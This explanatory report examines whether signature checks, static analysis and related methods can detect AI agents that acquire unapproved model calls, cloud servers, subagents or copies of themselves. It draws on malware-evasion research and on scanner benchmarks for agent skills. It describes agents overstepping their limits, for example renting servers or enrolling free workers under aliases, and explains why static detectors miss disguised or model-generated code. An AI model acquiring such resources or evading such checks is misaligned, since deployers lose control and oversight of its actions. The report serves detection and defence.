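# Can static and signature-based checks detect AI agents acquiring unauthorised compute or subagents?

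## Unauthorised computing by AI agents and the kinds of check that could reveal it

An AI agent is a program in which a language model picks actions and other software carries them out. An agent can obtain more computing by sending work to a second model, starting a job on a rented server, launching further agents or, in principle, installing a copy of itself on another machine. Any such action is unsanctioned if the deployer, the organisation that runs the agent and answers for what it does, has not approved it, whether or not it does harm. Real cases include those of ROME, an agent at the Chinese company Alibaba, and of OpenAI's agents in an incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

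Antivirus products have long searched for known patterns and examined code before it runs. Whether either method can reveal an AI agent's unauthorised computing depends on what traces the agent leaves and who holds the record of them.

### How an agent works

An AI agent acts directly on the text a language model produces, whereas a chatbot returns the text to a person, who decides what to do with it. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026), a paper on finding unapproved agents on company laptops, defines an agent by three properties: it reaches a language model, over the internet or on the same machine; it runs a loop that turns the model's output into actions; and it has tools that act on its surroundings, such as a command line, the file system or a web browser. The programmer Simon Willison gives a shorter definition in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed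 upon definition* (2025): an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". Willison considered adding that a user sets the goal, but left it out because in some systems another model does.

*How the agent loop works*, the AI company Anthropic's documentation for building agents on its Claude models, gives an example of the loop. A user asks the agent to fix the failing tests in one file. The model outputs a request to run the tests, and the surrounding software runs them and returns three failures. The model then requests the contents of two files, and on the next turn it requests an edit and another test run. All the tests pass, so the model outputs a plain sentence with no further request, and the loop ends after four turns. A harder job can take dozens of tool calls. The software doesn't limit the number of turns or the cost unless the deployer sets a cap.

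The model only produces text. The software around it, called scaffolding, carries out every request, so a deployer can record, block or alter requests before anything happens. However, an agent can write and start a script that then calls models or services without sending further requests through the scaffolding. Canale and Soulis count such leftover scripts and automations as unapproved software in their own right.

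### Four events

An unsanctioned model call is a request to a model, or through an account, that the deployer has not approved. For example, a shop might ask its agent to sort customer complaints, and the agent might pass them to a cheaper model at another company, using an access key (a string of characters that identifies the account to be billed) that it found in an old settings file. Canale and Soulis list several routes for such a call: the model's maker, cloud platforms that resell the model, aggregators that offer hundreds of models through one service, relays that forward requests under an arbitrary domain name, and models that run on the user's own machine and produce no outside traffic.

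An unsanctioned cloud job is work that an agent runs on a rented computer without approval. For example, an analyst needs a sales report by Monday that takes a long time to run, and the agent starts a large server in the company's account and leaves it running over the weekend. Approval can also be partial. Zhu and Wang (2026) observe in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* that the same permitted request can return a server with narrow read access or one with much broader permissions. The deployer may have approved a server but received one that can do far more than the task required.

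A subagent is an agent that another agent starts to do part of its work. For example, an office manager might ask an agent to compare twelve hotels, expecting it to work alone, and the agent might start twelve subagents, one per hotel. Starting subagents is ordinary behaviour. *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, includes "multiple sub-agents" in its description of agent systems, and according to Anthropic's documentation on subagents, the model chooses when to start them and how many. Each subagent makes its own billable model calls and can start more subagents, so "one prompt can grow into a tree of agents". The deployer can cap the depth of the tree, the number of agents running at once and the total spend. A subagent is therefore unsanctioned only if it goes beyond what the deployer allowed,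 and if the deployer set no cap and wrote down no rule, it may be hard to say whether a given subagent was sanctioned.

A copy can be of the agent or of the model. The agent consists of scaffolding, instructions and credentials, and can be very small. An agent told to watch a website overnight might install itself on a colleague's laptop in case the first machine shuts down, and the copy would still call the same remote model. Copying the model means copying its weights, the numbers that training produced. Those files are usually far larger, but anyone who has them can run the model without its provider. Anthropic's software also offers a "fork", a subagent that starts with a copy of the conversation so far. A fork counts as a subagent rather than a copy because it duplicates neither the agent's program nor the weights.

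One episode can contain several of these events. For example, an agent that installs a copy of itself on a rented server has started a cloud job, and the copy will soon make model calls. A check that misses the copying may still detect those calls.

### Five kinds of check

A signature check searches for a known pattern, such as a file name, a byte sequence or the format of an access key. NIST's glossary entry *signature* links the term to attacks and gives a string of bytes from a virus as an example, but the method works just as well on harmless software, where the signature could be the file name of a popular coding agent. Someone must list the pattern beforehand, and a home-made agent may have no pattern to list. Canale and Soulis note that such an agent may leave no trace on disk except that of the general-purpose program that runs it.

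Static analysis examines a program without running it. According to IEEE's *Static Analysis*, the method's main attraction is that it reasons about all possible executions, so it can expose behaviour that a test run happens not to trigger. This could work well on a script that contacts a model service. An agent is harder to analyse because its scaffolding loop carries out whatever the model requests, and those requests do not exist until the agent runs. Since the same unchanged program may edit a file in one run and rent a server in the next, static analysis can establish that an agent is able to rent a server, but not that it did.

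Runtime monitoring observes a program's processes, connections and requests while it runs. Microsoft's logging tool Sysmon, for instance, can record new processes, network connections and domain-name look-ups, together with the process responsible. A company's network gateway, by contrast, logs a connection to a model service but not which program opened it, so, as Canale and Soulis point out, a script that nobody approved looks just like an approved program using the same service. Some runtime rules are based only on behaviour. One might flag any program that holds an internet connection and also runs commands, regardless of the product or service involved.

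Resource accounting compares the computing, model use, money or data transfer that an agent consumed with what the deployer approved. It doesn't depend on recognising what an agent looks like. Anthropic's software reports the model use and cost of each run when the agent's loop ends, and a spending cap also covers subagents. Resource accounting is weak at detecting the use of free resources. Zhu and Wang describe an agent that enrols four free workers under four aliases when the deployer allowed only one. Because the bill is zero, a budget rule doesn't flag the extra workers.

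Runtime authorisation requires a permission check before an agent can use a resource it has obtained, which is separate from permission to request it. Anthropic's software lets a deployer approve or block a tool call before it runs, so the deployer can decide whether an agent may request a server. Zhu and Wang would add a check after the server is obtained, withholding it until the provider's records confirm that what it can actually do fits the task. This check is meant to prevent unauthorised use, but a refusal also leaves a record that someone can investigate.

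The checks read different records, and the deployer does not hold all of them.

| Check | What it reads | Who usually holds the record |
|---|---|---|
| Signature check | Files, settings, lists of installed software | Deployer |
| Static analysis | Source code or program files | Deployer, for code on its own machines |
| Runtime monitoring | Processes, connections, the agent's log of tool calls | Deployer for its own machines and network; cloud provider for activity inside its service |
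| Resource accounting | Bills, model usage, server hours, data transfer | Model provider and cloud provider, which report to the account holder; deployer for its own usage logs and network traffic |
| Runtime authorisation | The deployer's limits, and what the new resource can do | Deployer for the limits; the resource's provider for the rest |

A deployer can normally expect to get a provider's records only for accounts in the deployer's own name. If an agent opens a free account elsewhere or uses someone else's key, the provider of that account holds the best evidence but may have no reason to suspect anything. The deployer's only evidence may be one connection in a network log.

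### Authorised or malicious

Malware detection looks for harmful code, which is mostly the wrong thing to look for when an AI agent uses computing resources without authorisation. An agent that starts a server may issue exactly the command an engineer would, through the same official tool and with a valid credential. The difference is whether the deployer approved the action, and neither the code nor the command shows that. Canale and Soulis make the same point about agents on laptops. Because an agent acts with its user's rights and at its user's request, the relevant question is whether the tool is authorised.

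Employees who misuse legitimate access pose an older version of this problem. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, lists such insiders among the things an intrusion detector should catch. Axelsson recommends signatures for violations that a written policy can easily spell out. For abuses that are hard to spell out, he suggests anomaly detection, which flags whatever is unusual for a given user or machine. I think this is harder to do for an agent than for an employee, because an agent's normal work can vary so much from one task to the next.

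Unauthorised computing does not require an attacker. NIST separates attacks on a model from the risk that an uncompromised model threatens security through its own behaviour, for example by satisfying the literal wording of a goal in a way nobody intended. In that case, there may be no malicious file for a check to find.

Signature checks are still useful when a policy specifies which agents may be installed. If a company has approved no agents on its accounting machines, finding an agent's file name on one of them is enough to show that the agent is unauthorised. The checks are inadequate when the policy covers what an approved agent may do. If the company has approved a coding agent, finding it installed doesn't show whether it has started an unsanctioned cloud job, because starting the job doesn't change the installed files.

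### Recall, precision and time to detection

Recall is the share of real cases that a detector flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are real cases. When real cases are rare, a detector with high recall usually has very low precision.

Suppose a company's agents complete 100,000 tasks in a month, and in 10 of them an agent acquires computing that nobody approved. A detector that catches 90% of real cases (its recall) and wrongly flags 1% of harmless tasks (its false-alarm rate) would catch 9 of the 10. It would also flag about 1,000 of the 99,990 harmless tasks. Only 9 of the roughly 1,009 alarms would be real, a precision of 0.9%, so reviewers would have to read more than a hundred alarms for each real case.

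In general, if *p* is the share of tasks that are real cases, *R* the recall and *F* the false-alarm rate, then

precision = *pR* / (*pR* + (1 − *p*)*F*).

When *p* is tiny, false alarms far outnumber real ones unless *F* is tiny too. In the invented company, *F* would have to fall to about one harmless task in 11,000 before half the alarms were real.

Axelsson worked this out for a small computer network with a million log entries a day and two intrusions, each touching ten entries. With perfect recall and a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000, about 66% of alarms are real. Cutting recall to 70% lowers that share only to 58%, while raising the false-alarm rate to one in 1,000 lowers it to about 2%, even with perfect recall. Axelsson makes clear that the inputs are assumptions, but the conclusion that the false-alarm rate affects precision far more than recall does is not tied to their exact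 values.

False alarms are a bigger problem when the behaviour a deployer is looking for is rare. Staff use of unapproved AI is common. Canale and Soulis cite a 2025 survey in which 44% of employees admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's policies. An approved agent that rents a server without being asked is presumably much rarer, so a larger share of the alerts for it would be false. The problem is worse for a rule that checks every network connection than for one that compares a month's spending with a budget, because the first has many more chances to be wrong.

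Time to detection is the time between an event and its recognition by someone able to act on it. An unread alarm therefore does not count as detection. Poor precision wastes effort and also delays detection, because people who get mostly false alarms stop looking. The delay also depends on when the check runs. The detector that Canale and Soulis built scans a laptop once an hour, while a small agent can finish its work in seconds. Continuous logging would record that agent, but someone would still have to find it in the logs. A monthly bill may arrive weeks after the server has shut down. Runtime authorisation happens before the agent can use the resource, provided that access to the resource goes through the check.

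## How malware defeats static detection

A check that judges programs from their files alone cannot avoid making some mistakes. Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, showed this with a short argument about viruses, which he defined as programs that infect other programs.

### The limit on any detector

No detector can correctly decide, for every program, whether it is a virus. Cohen proves this by imagining a program that makes any such detector wrong: it runs the detector on its own code, then does the opposite of what the answer implies. If the answer is "virus", the program infects nothing, so it isn't a virus. If the answer is "not a virus", the program infects other programs, so it is one.

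The result doesn't depend on Cohen's contrived program. Evans reaches the same conclusion in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* from the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will ever stop. Someone could take any program, prevent it from changing real files, and attach an infection to its end. The combined program would infect something only if the original program stops. A perfect virus detector could therefore determine whether any given program stops, but Alan Turing proved that no program can do this for every program.

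The same reasoning applies if the attached step starts a server in a company's cloud account instead of spreading an infection, so a perfect static check for cloud jobs is also impossible. More generally, Rice's theorem shows that no program can decide, for every program, whether it has a particular behaviour, unless all programs have it or none do. Selcuk, Orhan and Batur list several problems in malware analysis that are undecidable in this sense, including whether a program contains behaviour that only a certain trigger sets off.

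These proofs show that every detector gets some programs wrong, but not how often this happens among the programs people actually run, so detectors can still be useful. Evans points out that a detector can avoid all false alarms by flagging nothing, or catch every virus by flagging everything. Commercial detectors fall between these extremes. Cohen also accepted flagging some harmless programs and missing some viruses in order to catch many others. He noted that a specific check can always catch a specific virus, for example by looking for a known first line. But a virus writer who knows about the check can change that line.

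Cohen and Evans disagree about whether the limit also applies to detectors that watch a program run. Cohen thought it did. A compiler that compiles a new version of itself meets his definition of a virus, and whether a given run is harmful depends on the code the compiler receives, which would again have to be judged by appearance. Evans sees no theoretical reason why a behavioural detector could not be perfect, and thinks the hard part is defining bad behaviour precisely. Both can be right if they are describing different tasks. A monitor that blocks a precisely defined action only has to recognise that action when it happens, whereas Cohen's detector has to work out whether a legitimate-looking action serves a bad purpose. Starting a server without a recorded approval is a precisely defined action if the deployer keeps records of approvals.

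### What a disguise hides from a scanner

Most early experiments on how often static detectors fail in practice tested disguised malware. Packing compresses or encrypts a program so that its original instructions appear only in memory, once the program runs. A scanner that reads the file finds a short unpacking routine and a block of apparently meaningless data. Obfuscation changes how the instructions look but not what they do, so the byte sequence in a signature may no longer occur in the file. Some viruses also change their own code each time they spread, so a signature taken from one copy fails on the next.

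Christodorescu and Jha (2003), in *Static Analysis of Executables to Detect Malicious Patterns*, tested three commercial scanners (Norton, McAfee and Command) on four viruses, including Chernobyl and Hare, which had been well known for years. All three scanners found every original virus, but none found any of the versions the researchers had altered with simple disguises. The researchers also built their own detector, SAFE, which compares a program's structure with a general description of the virus and ignores superficial differences. SAFE found every version, but its designers had chosen the disguises themselves and did not test encryption.

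SAFE was also slow. It took about 16 minutes to scan a harmless one-megabyte program, according to Lomas's course slides, also titled *Static Analysis of Executables to Detect Malicious Patterns*.

Disguising malware can defeat even detectors that analyse what code does, which should be harder to fool than ones that match bytes. In *Limits of Static Analysis for Malware Detection*, Moser, Kruegel and Kirda disguised three worms (programs that spread by themselves across a network) and tested them on a detector of this kind that other researchers had built. It searched for code that looks up the program's own file and copies it elsewhere, which is roughly what a static check for self-copying agents would also need to find. The detector recognised all three original worms but none of the disguised ones, because it could no longer determine which system functions they called or whether the file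 they looked up was the one they copied.

| Detector | Originals found | Disguised versions found |
|---|---|---|
| Norton, McAfee and Command (2003) | 12 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| SAFE (2003) | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| McAfee, Kaspersky, AntiVir and Ikarus (2007) | 12 of 12 | 4 of 12 |
| Detector that searched for self-copying (2007) | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The figures for commercial scanners count each pairing of a scanner with a virus or worm. The four successes in 2007 came from McAfee and AntiVir, whose signatures matched parts of the worms' data, which the disguise had not changed. Moser and colleagues found that altering a few bytes of that data defeated those signatures too.

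A disguise is useful only if the program still works, so Moser and colleagues tested theirs on 93 standard Linux utilities. The disguised utilities passed all 210 checks in their test suite. Their code grew by 237% on average, and demanding programs ran about 50% slower. Malware authors would have little reason to mind, since their programs run on other people's computers.

Both experiments were small and used scanners that are now about twenty years old. They show that a disguise can defeat a static detector that works perfectly on the original, but not how often this happens today.

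### Undoing the disguise

Defenders can also remove a disguise before they scan. In *Malware Normalization*, Christodorescu, Kinder and colleagues built a tool that rewrites a disguised program into a plainer form for an ordinary scanner to check. They made 3,000 variants of one virus by rearranging its code. When they had disguised half of the program, the Sophos scanner detected 5% of the variants before normalisation and all of them afterwards. Norton and the free scanner ClamAV detected every variant without normalisation, because their signatures matched the virus's data.

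Packed programs were harder to detect. Across 90 packed samples, normalisation raised ClamAV's detection rate from 28.9% to 82.2%, the largest gain of the four scanners, and Norton's from 60.0% to 75.6%, the smallest. Some signatures depended on where the program starts, which normalisation could change. The tool also had to run each program inside a simulated computer to recover the packed code. The best answer to packing was therefore only partly static, which fits Moser and colleagues' conclusion that static detection needs to be supplemented with methods that observe a running program.

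Moser and colleagues claimed that one of their disguises was provably hard for any static analyser. It relies on 3SAT, a logic puzzle that involves finding true-or-false values that satisfy a long list of conditions. No known method solves 3SAT quickly in every case. Sheridan and Sherr, in *On Manufacturing Resilient Opaque Constructs Against Static Analysis*, objected that a type of puzzle can be hard in the worst case even if most examples of it are easy. They designed a stronger version and proved that an analyser required to be certain of its answer would need exponential time to defeat it.

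Sheridan and Sherr then defeated the disguise themselves, using a fast method that doesn't require certainty. It recognises the puzzles by their statistical profile and assumes the answer that such puzzles almost always have. If the recognition step works, the method finds every disguised branch, and they calculate that the chance of wrongly removing a genuine one is below six in a million. They supported this with proofs and simulations but did not test the method on real malware. They suspect, but have not proved, that all disguises of this kind have a similar weakness.

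The hardness proof gives malware no more protection than Cohen's theorem does, because both rule out only certainty, and a malware detector can work without it. A detector can treat signs of obfuscation as suspicious in themselves, but Moser and colleagues warned that this risks false alarms, since legitimate companies also obfuscate software to protect their intellectual property.

### Malware that every product missed

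Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) made a much larger and more recent measurement in *EMBER2024*. They collected 3.2 million files that people had submitted between September 2023 and December 2024 to VirusTotal, a service that scans each file with about 70 antivirus products. They trained a machine-learning classifier on the first 52 weeks of files to separate malicious files from harmless ones without running them. When tested on files from the last 12 weeks, it caught 94.48% of the malicious files and wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless ones.

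That is a good result for a check that takes little compute, but the false alarms would still be a nuisance. If one in a thousand files a company scans were malicious, only about 9% of the classifier's alarms would be real. Joyce and colleagues note that many detection tasks need a false-alarm rate below 0.1%.

They also assembled a "challenge" set of 6,315 malicious files that none of the products had flagged at first. At least five independent products flagged each file when VirusTotal scanned it again a month or more later. The classifier scored 0.9971 on the ordinary test files but 0.5722 on the challenge files, using a measure that summarises precision across all levels of recall, where 1 is perfect.

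Part of that drop occurred because malicious files were rarer in the challenge test, which lowers precision by itself. Half of the ordinary test files were malicious, compared with about 2% of the challenge test files (6,315 malicious files mixed with 303,000 harmless ones). But rarity can't explain most of the drop. Joyce and colleagues ran another test with the same harmless files and even fewer malicious ones, 2,709 files from malware families absent from the classifier's training data, and the classifier scored 0.8992. The files that evaded the antivirus products were therefore harder for the classifier than malware that was merely unfamiliar.

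Even the challenge set probably makes static detection look better than it is. It includes a file only if several products eventually recognised the file as malicious. Malware that no product ever recognised would be labelled "harmless", so a classifier that missed it would be scored as correct.

Quick checks remain worthwhile because much malware is a variation on something already known, and its writers are often careless. In the same data, Joyce and colleagues identified 6,787 malware families across the training and test files, and 12 of them accounted for 34% of the malicious files. Christodorescu and Jha note that one signature covered three versions of Chernobyl because they differed mainly in the date on which they did their damage. A scanner that catches only familiar threats still removes many of them, leaving fewer threats for slower methods to examine.

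### An agent's actions are not in its file

A working agent fits in a few dozen lines of code, as Canale and Soulis point out. Those lines may hold little more than a loop, a connection to a model and a tool for running commands. Suppose such an agent rents a server on Tuesday afternoon. The command came from the model's reply, which may have arrived from another company's computers, and it was never in the agent's file. Nobody packed or disguised anything, yet a scanner that reads the file finds no trace of the server. (Malware that calls a model for its instructions has the same property.)

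An agent's commands are harder for a static check to detect than packed code. Packed code is still in the file, and the unpacking method in *Malware Normalization* relies on the program restoring the same code on every run, whatever its inputs. An agent has no fixed hidden program to recover, because its next command depends on the task, the model's reply and the results of earlier commands. Running the agent once in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, shows only one example of what it might do.

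Shi, Du and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, describe an agent as executing a "program" that it puts together at runtime from natural language. They extend the halting-problem argument to agents and prove that no static verifier can decide, for every possible agent, whether it will stay within a fixed set of permissions. The proof is sound for an idealised agent that can run for ever. It doesn't strictly apply to a real agent with a cap on its turns, because such an agent has a finite number of possible runs, although there are far too many to check one by one. The more basic problem is that the agent's file may contain neither the user's task nor the model's weights. Without these, nobody could work out from the file which command the agent will run on a given day, even with unlimited time.

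If an agent's only cloud account has no permission to rent servers, the agent can't rent one through that account, whatever the model outputs. Enforcing a permission doesn't require predicting whether the agent will try to exceed it. Shi and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that static access controls are "structurally incapable" of governing agents.

Static analysis is better at establishing what an agent could do than what it will do. Santra, Kirat and colleagues (2026) explain in *ACaM* that older analysers struggle even with this because they assume that the code fixes how a program's parts interact, whereas in an agent the model chooses which tool to use next. Their system, ACaM, maps every route the model could choose. In one example, an agent has a tool that fetches news and leaves its access key in shared memory, and another that sends the contents of that memory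 to a server that stores the user's preferences. Each tool looks harmless alone, but together they can leak the key.

Santra and colleagues ran ACaM on 43 real agents. On the 24 they had labelled by hand, it scored 98.3% on a measure that combines precision and recall. ACaM's map includes places where the agent's code starts other processes or hands work to another agent, so it could presumably reveal a built-in route to a subagent. But the evaluation covered dangers such as leaked credentials and unsafe code execution, not unauthorised computing. ACaM also needs readable source code, and it doesn't cover obfuscated code or remote components that it can't inspect.

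A list of an agent's abilities rules out very little if the agent has an unrestricted command line, because it can then do nearly anything its user can do. *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (2026) compares three agent tools that contain the same command-execution operation and argues that the operation alone doesn't determine the security implications.

Looking for missing limits may be a better use of static analysis. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) describes how to find loops in which an agent could repeat costly actions without an effective limit. A deployer could fix such a loop before it ran up a bill. *Agents as Software* (2026) proposes also checking prompts, tool descriptions and policies, since they exist before an agent runs. An instruction such as "resolve the issue" doesn't specify which tools the agent may use or which actions need approval. These checks can prevent unauthorised computing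 but can't show that it has happened.

### Where the comparison with malware fails

Malware research usually assumes an author who wants to get past the scanner. Canale and Soulis assume that most unapproved agents on company laptops come from employees who install them to get work done or developers who write their own, and that neither group tries to hide them. Their design relies on this assumption, but they did not measure it. They also cite a 2025 survey in which 61% of employees avoided revealing that they had used AI, but not telling a manager is different from disguising a program. If the assumption is right, signatures for well-known agents should last longer than signatures for malware, because nobody is changing the files to escape them. Signatures still won't help with home-made agents, which have no product name or installer to look for.

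Deployers also have powers that antivirus companies lack. An antivirus company has to judge files from strangers, and its customers would complain if it blocked every program it failed to understand. A deployer can block such programs on its own machines. It can keep a list of permitted programs, ask for their source code and refuse anything that an analyser cannot resolve. ACaM already labels such code "unknown" instead of safe. Cohen's argument does not rule out this policy, because it concerns detectors that must be right about every program, and a deployer may accept turning away some harmless ones.

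The deployer's control has gaps, however. Canale and Soulis concede that a determined user with administrator rights can defeat a detector on a laptop, and that a detector outside a virtual machine cannot see agents inside it. An agent with its user's rights may also write and start a new script after the deployer has inspected everything on the machine. If the agent starts a program on a server in someone else's account, the deployer has no file to scan.

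## Searching code for model keys and prompts

Signature checks have their best chance of finding unsanctioned model calls when they search code for access keys and prompts. A program that calls a commercial model needs a key and at least one prompt, and both have recognisable forms. Programmers often write both into the code, so a file may contain them even if it does not contain the agent's next command.

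Every cloud provider of language models requires a key and uses it to track usage, according to *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026), a handbook for researchers. Providers give their keys distinctive formats. Some of Anthropic's begin with "sk-ant-api03", which is very unlikely to appear in ordinary text or code by chance. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) reports 572 matches for key patterns in content that AI agents had posted on the social network Moltbook, including at least one in Anthropic's format.

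Prompts vary more than keys, but prompts embedded in programs tend to share features. The program has to use the model's reply without a person editing it, so the prompt often assigns the model a role and instructs it to return code or commands with no explanation. Plain English like this stands out in a program file.

### SentinelLABS's search of VirusTotal

In 2025 SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, used both features to look for malware that calls language models, as Delamotte and Bernadett-Shapiro describe in *LABScon25 Replay*. The team wrote rules for YARA, a tool that searches files for patterns of text or bytes, and ran them over a year of files on VirusTotal. The rules matched the key formats of particular providers, including an encoded identifier that OpenAI puts in its keys. The team found more than 7,000 files containing over 6,000 different keys.

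Cyber Security News attributes most of the matches to developers who had mistakenly left working keys in their programs. This error is common with all kinds of credentials. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) cites a count by the security company GitGuardian of about 23.8 million hard-coded secrets in code published on GitHub in 2024.

To narrow the matches, the team looked closely at files with several keys, because a malware author may include spares in case a provider revokes one. It also searched program files for prompts. Pattern matching can find a prompt but can't determine its purpose, so the team had a small language model judge whether each prompt was malicious.

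This led the team to MalTerminal, a Windows program that lets its user choose between ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files for payment, and a reverse shell, which gives an attacker remote control of a machine. It then prompts OpenAI's GPT-4 to write the code. The Hacker News (2025) reports that MalTerminal used an address that OpenAI deprecated in early November 2023, so it probably dates from before then. That would make it the earliest known malware of its kind. SentinelLABS found no evidence that anyone had used it in an attack, and its author may have meant it as a demonstration or a tool for security testing.

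The search for prompts found many other tools. *Researchers expose MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled malware pioneer* (Paganini, 2025) lists an assistant for security testers, an agent that looks people up, and programs that find or insert software vulnerabilities. Some of these have legitimate uses, so even a prompt that describes an attack doesn't prove that its author is a criminal.

### Precision without recall

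The key search probably has high precision for finding files that contain a model key, because the key formats are distinctive. Its precision for finding malware is below 50%, and perhaps far below, since most of the matches were leaks.

*Same Name, Different Server* (2026) measured a similar gap in tool servers, which are programs that give agents extra tools. A manual check of 414 results from its pattern scanner found precision of 79% to 93% for problems with a narrow written form, such as an access token in a particular part of a request, but only 17% to 24% for problems that depended on what the program later did with a value.

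Even a narrow pattern can match strings that aren't real keys, because programmers put dummy keys in their examples. *WildCode Revisited* (2025) searched people's conversations with a chatbot for many kinds of credentials, and reports that 111 of the 209 flagged conversations (53%) contained real secrets.

SentinelLABS's figures don't show recall, because nobody knows how many files on VirusTotal call a model for malicious purposes, including files with no key to match. The 7,000 files could be nearly all of the relevant ones or a small fraction.

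Some programs fall outside the search. PromptLock, experimental ransomware, runs an open model on the local machine, so it needs no provider's key. A program can also read its key from an environment variable, a setting stored outside the code. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) points out that existing detectors look for secrets written as text in code, so they miss credentials that pass through environment variables or appear in an agent's plain-language instructions.

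### Malware that gets its code from a model

Signatures cannot match code that malware gets from a model, because that code is not in the file. The same is true of an agent's commands. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes two examples of such malware. PROMPTFLUX prompts Google's Gemini model to rewrite the malware's own source code, apparently to escape antivirus signatures. Google considered it experimental because part of the rewriting function was switched off and the program could not yet compromise a victim's machine. The Russian state-backed group APT28 deployed the other, PROMPTSTEAL, against Ukraine. It prompted a model hosted by Hugging Face for commands to collect documents and system information.

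However, both programs contained material that a file search could match. PROMPTSTEAL's commands came from the model, but the prompts that requested them were in the program. PROMPTFLUX had a hard-coded key, and one version instructed Gemini to keep that key in every rewrite. A signature based on the key's format would therefore still work after each hourly rewrite, even though the rewrite might defeat a signature based on the rest of the code.

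QUIETVAULT, another program in Google's report, is harder to find this way. It steals credentials and searches for more using AI tools the victim has already installed. It contains a prompt, but it presumably doesn't need its own model key.

Checking network traffic doesn't reliably catch what code searches miss. Delamotte warns in *LLM Malware In the Wild* that malware's calls to a model look identical to legitimate ones. The internet company Akamai also found malware that exchanged commands and stolen data with its operator through a web address ending in the same path as OpenAI's chat service. A rule that checked only the address would have recorded a model request, although there may have been no model there.

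The disguise was easy to detect because the requests lacked the model name, messages and access key that a real request normally includes. Akamai compared them with traffic to 151 such addresses among its customers, and all of the genuine traffic roughly followed the standard format. Ordinary signatures also worked, since VirusTotal already listed the file as malicious and several YARA rules matched it. But a search for model keys would probably have missed the program because it didn't need a key.

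*The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026), by Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, is more optimistic about existing defences. The team collected 405 malware samples with some connection to AI. Only 12 had appeared on customers' machines, and the company's product raised an alert for each. Unit 42 concludes that AI changes how people write malware but not how it runs.

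That conclusion goes further than the 12 samples allow. They came from five families, and in Unit 42's descriptions AI either helped write the code or served as bait, such as a fake AI app. Unit 42 doesn't describe any of them as calling a model while running. The records from customers' machines also end in June 2025, the month Google identified PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTSTEAL.

### Scanners for agent add-ons

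Agents can also acquire new behaviour from add-ons such as skills. A skill is a package of written instructions, often with scripts and settings, that an agent loads when a task seems to call for it. Several companies offer scanners that check skills before installation, and researchers tested many of them in 2026.

The largest of these tests is by Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *MalSkillBench*. They assembled 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 popular ones that they treated as harmless. They collected 703 of the malicious skills from public sites and took 27 from scanners' own test suites. A language model wrote the other 3,214, using patterns from known attacks, and the researchers kept a skill only if running it with a real agent in a sandbox produced evidence of the intended attack. They then tested nine scanners in 12 configurations. These are seven of them:

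| Scanner | Method | Precision | Recall | False alarms in 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | Many antivirus products | 99.5% | 21.6% | 4 |
| Snyk Agent Scan | Fixed rules | 93.2% | 28.7% | 82 |
| Cisco Skill Scanner | Fixed rules | 78.5% | 35.6% | 384 |
| SkillScan-Security | Fixed rules | 56.6% | 84.0% | 2,542 |
| AI-Infra-Guard | Language model | 84.6% | 86.6% | 620 |
| Cisco Skill Scanner | Rules and language model | 71.4% | 92.7% | 1,465 |
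| Sentry Skill Scanner | Rules and language model | 80.5% | 98.4% | 937 |

Fixed rules either missed most of the malicious skills or flagged most of the harmless ones. Guo and colleagues explain that a harmful step often looks like a normal one. Many harmless skills install a helper program or ask for an access token, and whether that is suspicious depends on the skill's stated purpose. A language model can compare each step with that purpose, which catches more malicious skills but also produces many false alarms.

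Half of the skills in this test were malicious, a far larger share than a deployer would meet in practice. The security company Snyk confirmed 76 malicious payloads among 3,984 skills on one marketplace, or about 2%. If 2% of skills were malicious and the scanners' error rates stayed the same, about 8% of the Sentry scanner's alarms would be real, compared with about 81% of VirusTotal's.

VirusTotal's figure may make it look more accurate than it is, because the harmless skills had already passed the marketplace's own security screening. *Context Matters* (2026) reports that VirusTotal flagged 36.2% of skills on the same marketplace, ClawHub. The paper also compares five scanners on 27,111 skills from another site. Of these skills, 2,370 were flagged by at least two scanners, but only 33 by all five.

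Recall depends heavily on the sample too. VirusTotal detected 87.9% of the 703 skills that came from public sites, four times its overall rate. Two accounts had uploaded 81% of those skills, and most of them delivered conventional malware, which antivirus products recognise well.

Two papers report very different results for Cisco's scanner run without a language model. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MaliciousSkillBench*, gave it only each skill's main instruction file and counted only high and critical warnings. It caught 2.5% of malicious skills and flagged 1.1% of harmless ones. Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Wears Markdown*, counted any warning, and found that it caught 91% of malicious skills and flagged 55% of harmless ones.

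Truong-Le and colleagues also tested which evidence helps most by having one system of language models judge the same 140 skills with different evidence each time. From the skills' contents alone, the system caught 68% of the malicious skills and wrongly flagged 21 of the 60 harmless ones. Adding records from a sandbox run raised recall to 79% and cut false alarms to five. Adding findings from static rules instead cut false alarms to three but lowered recall to 35%. Adding both raised recall to 85%, with five false alarms. The test was small, but it suggests that static findings are more useful when added to runtime evidence than when used in its place.

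*Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026) reports a similar result from a small test. A static analyser missed seven deliberately vulnerable tool servers written in JavaScript, but running them in a sandbox exposed all seven.

These tests provide little direct evidence about detecting unauthorised compute. Guo and colleagues sort malicious skills into 15 behaviours, and only "resource abuse", which includes mining cryptocurrency on the victim's machine, is closely related. The Sentry scanner caught more than 91% of the cases of each behaviour. But no category covers a skill that calls an unapproved model or starts extra subagents, and such a skill might not be malicious.

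### Which model calls a deployer can find

A deployer searching its own machines has an advantage over SentinelLABS because it can know which keys it has issued. If a script contains a model key that isn't on the deployer's list, the script is probably set up to use an account the deployer doesn't control. The deployer doesn't need to establish malicious intent, which was the hard part on VirusTotal. The search could find an employee's forgotten automation, a skill that carries its author's key, or a script an agent wrote with a key copied from elsewhere.

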